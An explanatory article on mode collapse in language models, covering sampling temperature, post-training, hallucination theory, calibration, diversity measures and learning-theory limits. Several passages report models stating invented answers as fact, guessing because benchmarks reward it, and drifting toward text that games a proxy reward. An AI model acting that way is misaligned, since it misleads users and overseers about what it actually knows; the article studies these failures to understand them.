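# Mode collapse in language models and the repetition of false claims across samples

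## How language models produce answers, and why some are false

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its output on one or a few answers although a wider spread would be appropriate. Researchers first noticed it in stories and jokes, but it also affects factual questions, because a collapsed model can repeat a falsehood as consistently as a fact. For example, a chat model asked for the title of an obscure chemist's doctoral dissertation in ten separate conversations might give the same title every time, even though no such dissertation exists.

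The user has an understandable reason to believe the title anyway, since ten witnesses who have never met are probably right if they give the same account of an accident. The ten answers are independent only in that no conversation influences another. They all come from one model, with one set of gaps in what it learned, so they can all contain the same error. When they will agree depends on how the model produces an answer.

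### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is a number called the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

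The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "The bridge opened in" and only three years are possible, each a single token, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | 1912 (logit 2) | 1913 (logit 1) | 1921 (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
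| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The software running the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the next position, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer. A complete answer drawn this way is called a sample. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt form the model's output distribution.

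Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but not their order. Halving the temperature squares each ratio, so 1912 is 2.7 times as likely as 1913 at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding has the same effect as this limit because it chooses the most likely token at every step. In the example, the chance that ten samples all give 1912 is less than 2% at temperature 1 and about 24% at 0.5. Under greedy decoding, all ten give 1912 unless small numerical differences in the hardware change the result, so the last nine samples add no information to the first.

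Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total *p*, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* at 0.9 and temperature 1, the years 1912 and 1913 together reach 91%, so the method drops 1921 and rescales the other two to 73% and 27%.

These settings vary by use. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, uses temperature 0 for most models and 0.6 for reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering), unless the developer recommends something else. These settings do not change the model's weights, the learned numbers from which it computes its logits. Training affects how concentrated the logits are before the settings are applied.

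### What each stage of training does

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights over an enormous body of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, whose output distribution approximates that of the text. It continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

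Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A model that has been through it is called an aligned model, whether or not its values are good. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on a far smaller set of prompts paired with suitable answers. The model learns the format of a conversation from these examples, and Lambert describes this stage as the base of the model's ability to follow instructions.

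In preference training, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, so truth counts to the extent that the rater recognises it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict such choices. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and instead uses the stored pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert explains that preference training is largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify, and that it often relies on noisy data and on a reward that is only a proxy for the real aim.

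In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program replaces the rater. It checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or whether the model's code runs correctly. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. This method suits questions whose answers are easy to check, which is seldom true of questions about an obscure dissertation.

Standard preference training and reinforcement learning raise reward while penalising distance from a reference model, usually the model at the start of that stage. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange text that scores well. DPO has the same trade-off built into its formula.

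### Why models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Repeating the question reveals the birthday error because the dates differ, but the letter-count error is harder to notice because the wrong answers fall on just two values.

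Their explanation begins with pretraining and grants the model a training text free of errors. Sort all plausible statements on a subject into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Then set a classification task in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

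rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures poor calibration, which is explained below, and they argue that ordinary pretraining keeps it small. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions someone's date, a classifier can do little better than guess at random. The misclassification rate then nears one half, and the guaranteed error rate nears 1. The proof also recovers an earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala about rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

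The theorem allows for models that make no errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that only recites an error-free training text, but these fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of language. Kalai and colleagues also cite related theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. That literature also uses the term "mode collapse" for the second failure. A collapsed model is not necessarily truthful, because the single answer it settles on may be false.

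Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, and it does remove some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining guessing to how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Of two models with equal knowledge, the one that always guesses gets the higher score, so developers who select for high scores will tend to choose it. This argument about incentives is less conclusive than the theorem. Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks stop penalising abstention, instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests.

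In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced an Artificial Analysis test that scores answers in a similar way. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention counts as zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. Models have no search tools and are prompted to answer only if confident. The paper also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or abstentions, among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The table shows this rate for leading models in autumn 2026. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Max" is the highest setting for how much reasoning a model does.

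| Model | Developer | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | OpenAI | November | 59% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so a rate of 11% on the remaining 42% means it gave a wrong answer to fewer than one question in twenty. Knowing more does not by itself lower the rate. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of all tested models, but it still guessed on most of the questions it missed. The gap between Google's models and the others suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. The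 rate has also not fallen steadily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but the next version of Astra guessed more. The test was revised after the September report, which makes older scores hard to compare with newer ones.

In the current test, a model answers each of the 3,000 questions once, so the test measures how often the model guesses but not whether it would repeat the same guess. Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a few models and found that the overall score barely changed, but the score could stay the same even if the models gave different wrong answers each time.

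### Calibration and AUROC

A model is well calibrated if its answers are correct about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. Researchers check this by grouping answers with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with the share that is correct. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model with no information about birthdays that gave each of 365 dates the same probability would be perfectly calibrated, because it would be right once in 365 attempts, but almost all its answers would be wrong.

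Good calibration would also make it useful to ask a model the same question ten times. If a well-calibrated model's most likely answer has a probability of 30%, it appears in about three of the ten samples, and the user can tell from the disagreement among the samples that the answer may be wrong. But if a model gives a false answer a probability of 99%, there is about a 90% chance that all ten samples will contain it, so the user would see no disagreement.

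Many methods for catching hallucinations give each answer a suspicion score, such as the number of different answers among ten samples. Researchers usually evaluate such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every wrong answer scores above every right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

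The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well on it even if its scores are useless as probabilities. It is also an average over all the errors in a test set, so a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss one group of errors completely. A detector that counts different answers gives the invented dissertation title, repeated ten times, the same score as a fact that the model gets right ten times.

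## What mode collapse means and how it is measured

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN has two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that is trained to tell these images from real ones. A mode is a peak of a distribution, and a large set of photographs has many peaks, perhaps one for each breed of dog. Mode collapse happens when a generator that should learn all the modes produces images from only a few, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. That paper also proves that if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by turning every random input into the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Complete collapse of this kind is rare in practice, but partial collapse, in which many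 images share the same colours or textures or show the same dog from different angles, is common, according to Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017).

### Janus's post and its correction

In November 2022, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, applied the term "mode collapse" to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. When Janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that the question had no single answer. The wording hardly changed between samples, even at temperature 1, and many tokens had probabilities above 99%.

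Janus also asked both models for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Rewording the request often changed the preferred number, usually to 33 or 42, and the most likely number had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. When the prompt asked for the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. It gave a fairly even spread when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, so it had not lost the ability to produce one. Questions and instructions, the formats most like its post-training examples, were the most likely to trigger the collapse.

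Janus argued that mode collapse is more than the effect of a low temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it moved far from the usual answer. When Janus changed words in the middle of an answer, the model often continued sensibly from the change and then returned to the same conclusion. Janus called such conclusions attractors and did not find them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

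Some of the examples were less extreme than they looked. One reader entered the question about bugs by itself and found that the evasive reply appeared in about 36% of samples, roughly as often as a plain "yes". When the prompt also asked for a clear and concise answer, more than 95% of the answers were straightforward.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but added a correction less than two weeks later, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI's documentation later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This undercut Janus's explanation but not the observations themselves. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the highly rated answers came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have been trained with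 RLHF.

In March 2023, a follow-up from Conjecture extended the comparison to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and code-davinci-002, the more likely base of both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, code-davinci-002 did not consistently have the most varied output, and on another prompt it had the least. The follow-up also repeated one of Janus's story prompts, in which a lawyer represents a Google chatbot and text-davinci-002 kept ending the story with the narrator walking out. The older base model, davinci, produced the same ending in six of ten samples, though at a temperature of only 0.3. The follow-up found no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning.

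A handful of prompts, most of them about numbers, cannot settle that question. One reader objected that text-davinci-003 was far harder to steer than text-davinci-002 when asked for poetry. But the exchange is a reason to define mode collapse by a model's outputs, whatever its training method.

### Three definitions

The follow-up defined mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*, then

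*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. A fair choice among the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number has a 70% probability and the others share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 2.87 bits.

Entropy is easy to calculate, but a fall in entropy can be harmless. A base model may answer a question with another question or a piece of a web page, and an assistant that stops doing this has lower entropy and is more useful. Entropy measured token by token can also miss a collapse. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, told Janus about a model that his team had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. The model steered every story towards a wedding party, however the story began. A reader of the follow-up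 pointed out that the text leading up to the wedding can vary a great deal, so the entropy of each next token may look normal even though every story ends the same way.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a broader definition, based on the answers themselves. In it, mode collapse means that aligned models increasingly favour a narrow set of responses over the wider range of plausible ones. The paper illustrates this with 100 responses from the open model Qwen3-8B to the prompt "Name a shade of blue". This definition covers the wedding stories and fits the experience of users, who see a good answer each time and do not notice the sameness. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen, notes that the loss of diversity is visible only across many outputs. The definition's weakness is that "narrow" and "plausible" have no fixed meaning.

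The strictest definition measures how far a model is from a target distribution, such as real respondents' answers when the model simulates an opinion poll. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) define a model as collapsed if two of its answers match more often than two answers from the target population. A model can then also fail by varying too much. Someone has to choose the target, though, and the same model may be too narrow for one target and too varied for another.

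Three other problems have similar names or symptoms:

- Model collapse results from training models on text that models generated. Repeated training of this kind removes the rare cases, or tails, of the distribution, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains. Mode collapse can occur in a model whose training text all came from people.
- A repetition loop is a passage that recurs within one text. In the follow-up's story test, the base model fell into loops of three or four sentences more often than the other models, so a model can be repetitive within a sample without being collapsed across samples.
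- Different models can resemble each other. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 language models, separates this similarity from the repetition of answers by a single model.

### Hard cases

Whether a narrow output counts as collapse depends on what spread would be appropriate for the prompt.

If a model answers "43" every time someone asks for 17 + 26, the entropy of its answers is zero, as it should be, because the sum has one right answer. When a prompt asks for a random number from 0 to 100, the model should instead give each number a probability of about 1%. The wording of the prompt still matters, because people are poor at choosing random numbers, and a model that imitates a person naming a number should not be perfectly even. Janus used the die to rule out imitation of people as the explanation for uneven answers, since a fair die is equally likely to land on any side.

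There is no exact standard for how varied a model's jokes should be, but a model that knows thousands should not keep telling the same few. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes and found that more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. Any one of these might be a good reply, so a person who asks once loses little. But someone who asks for ten jokes, or a magazine whose contributors all use the same model, gets much less variety than the model could offer.

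If historians disagree about the cause of a war, the model can give the same fair summary of the dispute in every sample without collapsing. But if it always presents one side's view as settled, its narrow output hides a disagreement in the sources. The answer about bugs was a different mistake, because it repeated a formula suited to disputed questions although nobody disputes that insects exist.

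When a model has not learned a fact, such as the title of an obscure dissertation, its output can also be appropriately narrow if it answers "I don't know" every time. If it guesses instead, its guesses should vary about as widely as its evidence allows. A model that gives the same invented title in every sample does neither, but this does not prove that post-training caused the repetition. A base model may also repeat a misconception that recurs in its pretraining text, in which case its narrow output matches the text it learned from.

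### Variety of answers and variety that reveals doubt

A reply under Janus's post defended some of the narrowing. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model gives it an 80% probability of being true. According to the reply, an assistant should say "probably" in every sample, rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in 20%, as a model that imitates a range of possible speakers might do. Most users see only one answer. If the model said "yes" and "no" at those rates, one user in five would receive the less likely answer, and nobody could tell from a single answer that the model was unsure.

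| The model's behaviour | Entropy | Doubt visible in one sample? | Doubt visible in ten samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "probably" | 0 bits | Yes | Yes, in the wording |
| "Yes" in 80% of samples, "no" in 20% | 0.72 bits | No | Usually: both answers appear 89% of the time |
| Always "yes" | 0 bits | No | No |

The argument works well for a model that puts its doubt into words, such as one that always says "probably", but not for one that always says "yes". Both models' answers have the same entropy, so entropy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

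Variety across samples can give a user several valid answers, or it can warn the user that the answers are unreliable. A user who asks for shades of blue may want all ten that the model produces. Ten different titles for one dissertation are useful only as a warning, since at most one can be correct. Post-training can remove that warning without harm if the model accurately expresses its uncertainty instead, for example by outputting "I'm not sure". If the model repeatedly states one of the titles as fact, the user can no longer tell from the samples that the title is unreliable.

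The reply accepted that users sometimes want the wider distribution and suggested that OpenAI offer both kinds of model. It also pointed out that people who used base models were already giving up variety, because they usually lowered the temperature or limited the choice of tokens to get reasonable answers.

### When avoiding errors conflicts with covering every valid answer

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved the conflict between errors and coverage that Kalai and colleagues mention. In their setting, a language is an infinite set *K* of valid strings, and everything outside it is a hallucination. The learner knows a list of candidate languages but not which one is *K*. It receives *n* random examples from *K*, which form the training set *S*ₙ, and produces a generator *G*ₙ. The support of the generator, written supp(*G*ₙ), is the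 set of all strings it could output with a probability above zero. As *n* grows, the learner should achieve two things:

consistency: Pr[supp(*G*ₙ) ⊆ *K* ∖ *S*ₙ] → 1

breadth: Pr[supp(*G*ₙ) ⊇ *K* ∖ *S*ₙ] → 1

A learner is consistent if it outputs only new valid strings. It has breadth if it can output every new valid string, and a learner without breadth suffers from mode collapse.

A small example, in which the strings are positive whole numbers, shows how these aims conflict. One candidate language contains all of them. Each of the others contains every even number but only the odd numbers up to some limit, with one such language for every limit. A learner that has seen odd numbers up to 99 cannot tell whether 99 is the limit or there is none. If it may output 101, it risks a hallucination. If it never goes beyond the odd numbers it has seen, it may leave out infinitely many valid ones.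 It can avoid errors by producing only even numbers, but then it has no breadth.

Under the theorem, consistency and breadth are incompatible whenever the candidate languages are not identifiable in the limit. Candidates are identifiable if some method, given more and more valid examples, eventually names the right language and keeps naming it from then on. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that most interesting collections of languages are not identifiable. Kalavasis and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction. A generator with both properties would have a support that exactly matched the unseen part of *K*. For any generator that produces text token by token, an algorithm can check whether a given string lies in the support. A learner could use this check to test which strings belong to *K* and so identify the language, which is impossible by assumption.

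The theorem covers chat models in principle, because they produce text token by token. But its definition of breadth is very different from variety in practice, because it depends on which answers are possible and not on how often they appear. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a chat model at temperature 1, with no tokens discarded, could produce any string. In the theorem's terms, the model has full breadth and is inconsistent, because its possible outputs include every falsehood. This would be true even if it told one joke 99.9% of the time. Top-p sampling removes some strings from the possible outputs, but the theorem still doesn't account for how often the remaining ones appear.

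The theorem applies only to learning from valid examples, so it also doesn't show that post-training must narrow a model. If the learner also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve both aims for any countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback in post-training could reduce hallucinations while limiting mode collapse. Ordinary preference training provides weaker information than these labels, because a rater who prefers one answer may be choosing between two true answers or two false ones.

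Later work found that the conflict depends on how much breadth one demands. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) write that the strictest definitions make mode collapse look inevitable, which increasingly fails to match how real models behave. One alternative lists the valid strings in order and measures the share that the generator eventually produces, over longer and longer stretches from the start of the list. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that a generator can guarantee a share of one half for every countable collection and still stop making errors. No higher share can be guaranteed because the process that supplies the examples can reveal the other half of the strings before the generator produces them.

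That average can hide large gaps. The same paper shows that for some collections, a generator required to cover every large region of the list cannot avoid leaving arbitrarily large areas almost empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds that the best achievable local coverage can take any value from zero to one half, depending on the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection for which no amount of hallucination improves breadth. In other cases, allowing a few errors helps a lot. Ganju and colleagues require the generator to produce each string before a deadline. For some collections, any generator that eventually stops hallucinating then achieves a share of zero, while one whose hallucination rate only shrinks towards zero can still reach one half if the deadlines are generous enough.

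### Measuring diversity

Studies of real models need measures that work on a limited number of samples. Entropy can be applied to tokens, to complete answers or to groups of answers, and the results can differ. A simple measure of wording is distinct-*n*, which uses *n*-grams, or sequences of *n* consecutive words:

distinct-*n* = number of different *n*-grams in the samples / total number of *n*-grams in the samples

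It equals 1 if no sequence ever recurs. Paraphrases raise the score even if they all say the same thing.

Embedding similarity aims at meaning instead. An embedding model turns each of *N* answers into a list of numbers, or vector, **e**ᵢ. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 if the model represents the texts as similar, and researchers average it over all pairs:

mean similarity = 2 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ), where cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

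A high average similarity suggests collapse, but the result depends on the embedding model. The March 2023 follow-up tried OpenAI's embeddings but abandoned them because they placed similar answers far apart.

Another approach sorts the answers into meaning clusters, which are groups that say the same thing in different words. The number of clusters is itself a measure of diversity. Applying the entropy formula to the share of samples in each cluster gives semantic entropy, which also reflects how evenly the samples fall. Across a set of questions, researchers can report the single-cluster rate:

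single-cluster rate = number of questions whose samples all fall into one cluster / total number of questions

None of these measures refers to a target. Total variation distance does. If the target gives outcome *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ and the model gives it *q*ᵢ, then

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

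These measures can give different results for the same answers. Suppose a user asks a model to flip a fair coin and collects ten samples: "It's heads", "Heads", "The coin landed heads", "Heads it is", "You got heads", "The result is heads", "It came up heads", "Heads this time", "It landed on heads" and "It landed on tails".

| Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 3.32 bits | 3.32 is the maximum for ten samples |
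| Distinct-2 | 20/22 = 0.91 | 1 means that no word pair recurs |
| Number of meaning clusters | 2 | 2 is the maximum for a coin |
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 bits | 1 bit for an even split |
| Total variation distance from a fair coin | 0.40 | 0 is an even split, 0.50 is always the same side |

Nine of the ten results are heads, so the total variation distance from an even split is 0.4, which indicates a strong bias. The other measures do not reveal it. The answers are almost perfectly diverse in wording, the number of clusters suggests full coverage, and the question would not count towards the single-cluster rate. Small samples need some caution, because even a fair coin flipped ten times has an average distance of about 0.12. But a fair coin produces a split of nine to one or worse only about 2% of the time.

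The single-cluster rate also depends on how the answers are sorted. "It landed on heads" and "It landed on tails" share most of their words, so a crude method might put them together and separate "Heads" from "It came up heads". Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The single-cluster rate was 40% when the samples were sorted by shared word pairs and 79% when the same samples were sorted by embeddings. The rate therefore means little unless the study states how it formed the clusters. *The One-Word Census* leaves much less room for differences in wording because it asks for one-word answers and counts exact matches.

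### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They call this the collision probability and compare the model's value with the target's:

*C*(*p*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²  and  *R* = *C*(model) / *C*(target)

A ratio *R* above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, or too much variety. At *R* = 2, the model has half as many effective choices as the target. In the coin example, the model's estimated collision probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, against 0.5 for a fair coin, so *R* is 1.64.

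The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B. They first had the models answer questions from three large opinion surveys as a person from a given demographic group, and compared their answers with those of real people in that group. Three models' answers were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level.

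The pattern changed when the same models wrote computer programs. Each model produced 32 solutions per problem, and the researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of accepted human solutions. They measured average similarity instead of exact matches because two complete programs almost never match. Both Gemma models were again too uniform, but both Qwen models varied more than the human programmers did, including Qwen3.5-4B, which had varied too little on the survey questions. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The comparison probably overstates the models' variety somewhat, because the human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may therefore consist of wrong solutions.

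Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. This divergence measures how much lower the log-probability of the target's answers is, on average, under the model than under the target. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A model that learns the target closely enough must therefore also learn its variety. In the survey tests, all four models came within 10% of the human level after fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers. Fine-tuning on less data could make things worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning.

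The reverse does not hold, since a model's answers can have the right amount of variety but the wrong proportions. If 70% of people agree with a statement but the model agrees only 30% of the time, both collision probabilities are 0.58 and *R* is 1. The total variation distance is 0.40, the same as for the biased coin.

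## How mode collapse differs from a low sampling temperature

A low temperature and mode collapse can both make a model give the same answer ten times. Anyone with access to the temperature setting can bring back the other answers by raising it to 1, where the software samples from the model's unaltered distribution. Mode collapse persists at temperature 1 because it is in the weights that produce that distribution.

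In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) measured a narrowing that comes partly from the sampling temperature. They gave OLMo, an open base model with about 1 billion parameters, the first few tokens of passages from its own pretraining text and counted the countries named in 20,000 continuations. Under greedy decoding, the UK and the United States each made up about 20% of the mentions, compared with 8% and 4% in the original passages. The greedy mentions were as varied as if 27 countries had been named equally often. The equivalent number was 42 at temperature 1 and 54 in the original text, so greedy decoding caused a little over half of the shortfall. The rest remained at temperature 1 in a model that had no post-training, so post-training is not the only source of narrowing.

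### New meanings or only new wordings

Raising the temperature and sorting the new samples by meaning can help distinguish mode collapse from the effect of a low sampling temperature. The prompt must have several acceptable answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Ten samples at temperature 0.2 might all compare time to a river. If samples at temperature 1 also mention thieves, trains and glaciers, the low temperature had suppressed them. If they only describe the river in new words, the model has probably collapsed on that prompt.

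Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a large version of this test in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings. At temperature 1, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They then raised the temperature to 2 and kept the text coherent with min-p sampling, which they set to discard every token less than a tenth as probable as the top token. Near-copies became rarer, but 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8.

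The 81% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the similarity comes from answering the same request in a similar style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared style doesn't explain all of the similarity.

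Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the content of 750 metaphors about time, which 15 newer models had produced at temperature 1. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but so did 36 other comparisons across the set, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Many of these others came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river. The river dominates, but the alternatives still occur, and a small test could miss them. A comparison with a 2% probability has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, against 87% in a hundred.

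Making token choices more random can also fail to make the meanings more varied. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied conversations between language models and found that some model families produced unexpectedly little variety across runs at temperature 2. The paper suggests that once a conversation becomes less coherent, the models are less able to develop a distinct idea in later replies, even though the wording varies more.

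### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

Post-training can sharpen a model's distribution over complete answers, and changing the token temperature cannot in general reproduce or reverse that. If post-training only doubled every logit, it would have the same effect as halving the temperature, and a user could cancel it exactly by setting the temperature to 2.

Suppose a model starts its answer with token A or token B, each with a probability of 0.5. Token A begins an invented dissertation title and has only one possible continuation. Token B begins an admission of doubt, which the model can phrase in ten equally likely ways. The title then has a probability of 0.5, and each phrasing of the admission has a probability of 0.05.

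Sharpening whole answers with a power of 2 means squaring these eleven probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. The square is 0.25 for the title and 0.0025 for each admission, or 0.025 for all ten together. The title's new probability is 0.25 / 0.275, or 0.91. A token temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but one token at a time. A and B are equally likely, so they stay at 0.5 each, and the ten continuations of B stay equal too.

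| | Title (A) | Each admission of doubt | All ten admissions (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Token temperature of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Whole answers squared | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Whole answers squared, then sampled at temperature 2 | 0.76 | 0.024 | 0.24 |

The model has become far more likely to state the title only because there are more ways to express doubt. Raising the temperature to 2 does not restore the original balance. The two opening tokens would become equally likely only as the temperature approached infinity, when every other token would be just as likely.

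Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two kinds of sharpening differ in general. Let α be the power, and consider all complete answers that begin with the text so far followed by token *x*. Before rescaling, the weight of *x* is

whole-answer sharpening: Σ *p*(answer)^α

token temperature of 1/α: (Σ *p*(answer))^α

The first formula raises each answer's probability to the power and then adds the results, so it gives more weight to a token that leads to a few very likely answers. The second adds the probabilities before raising the sum to the power, so a token that leads to many unlikely answers can get just as much weight. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which temperature sampling does at every token and whole-answer sharpening does only once.

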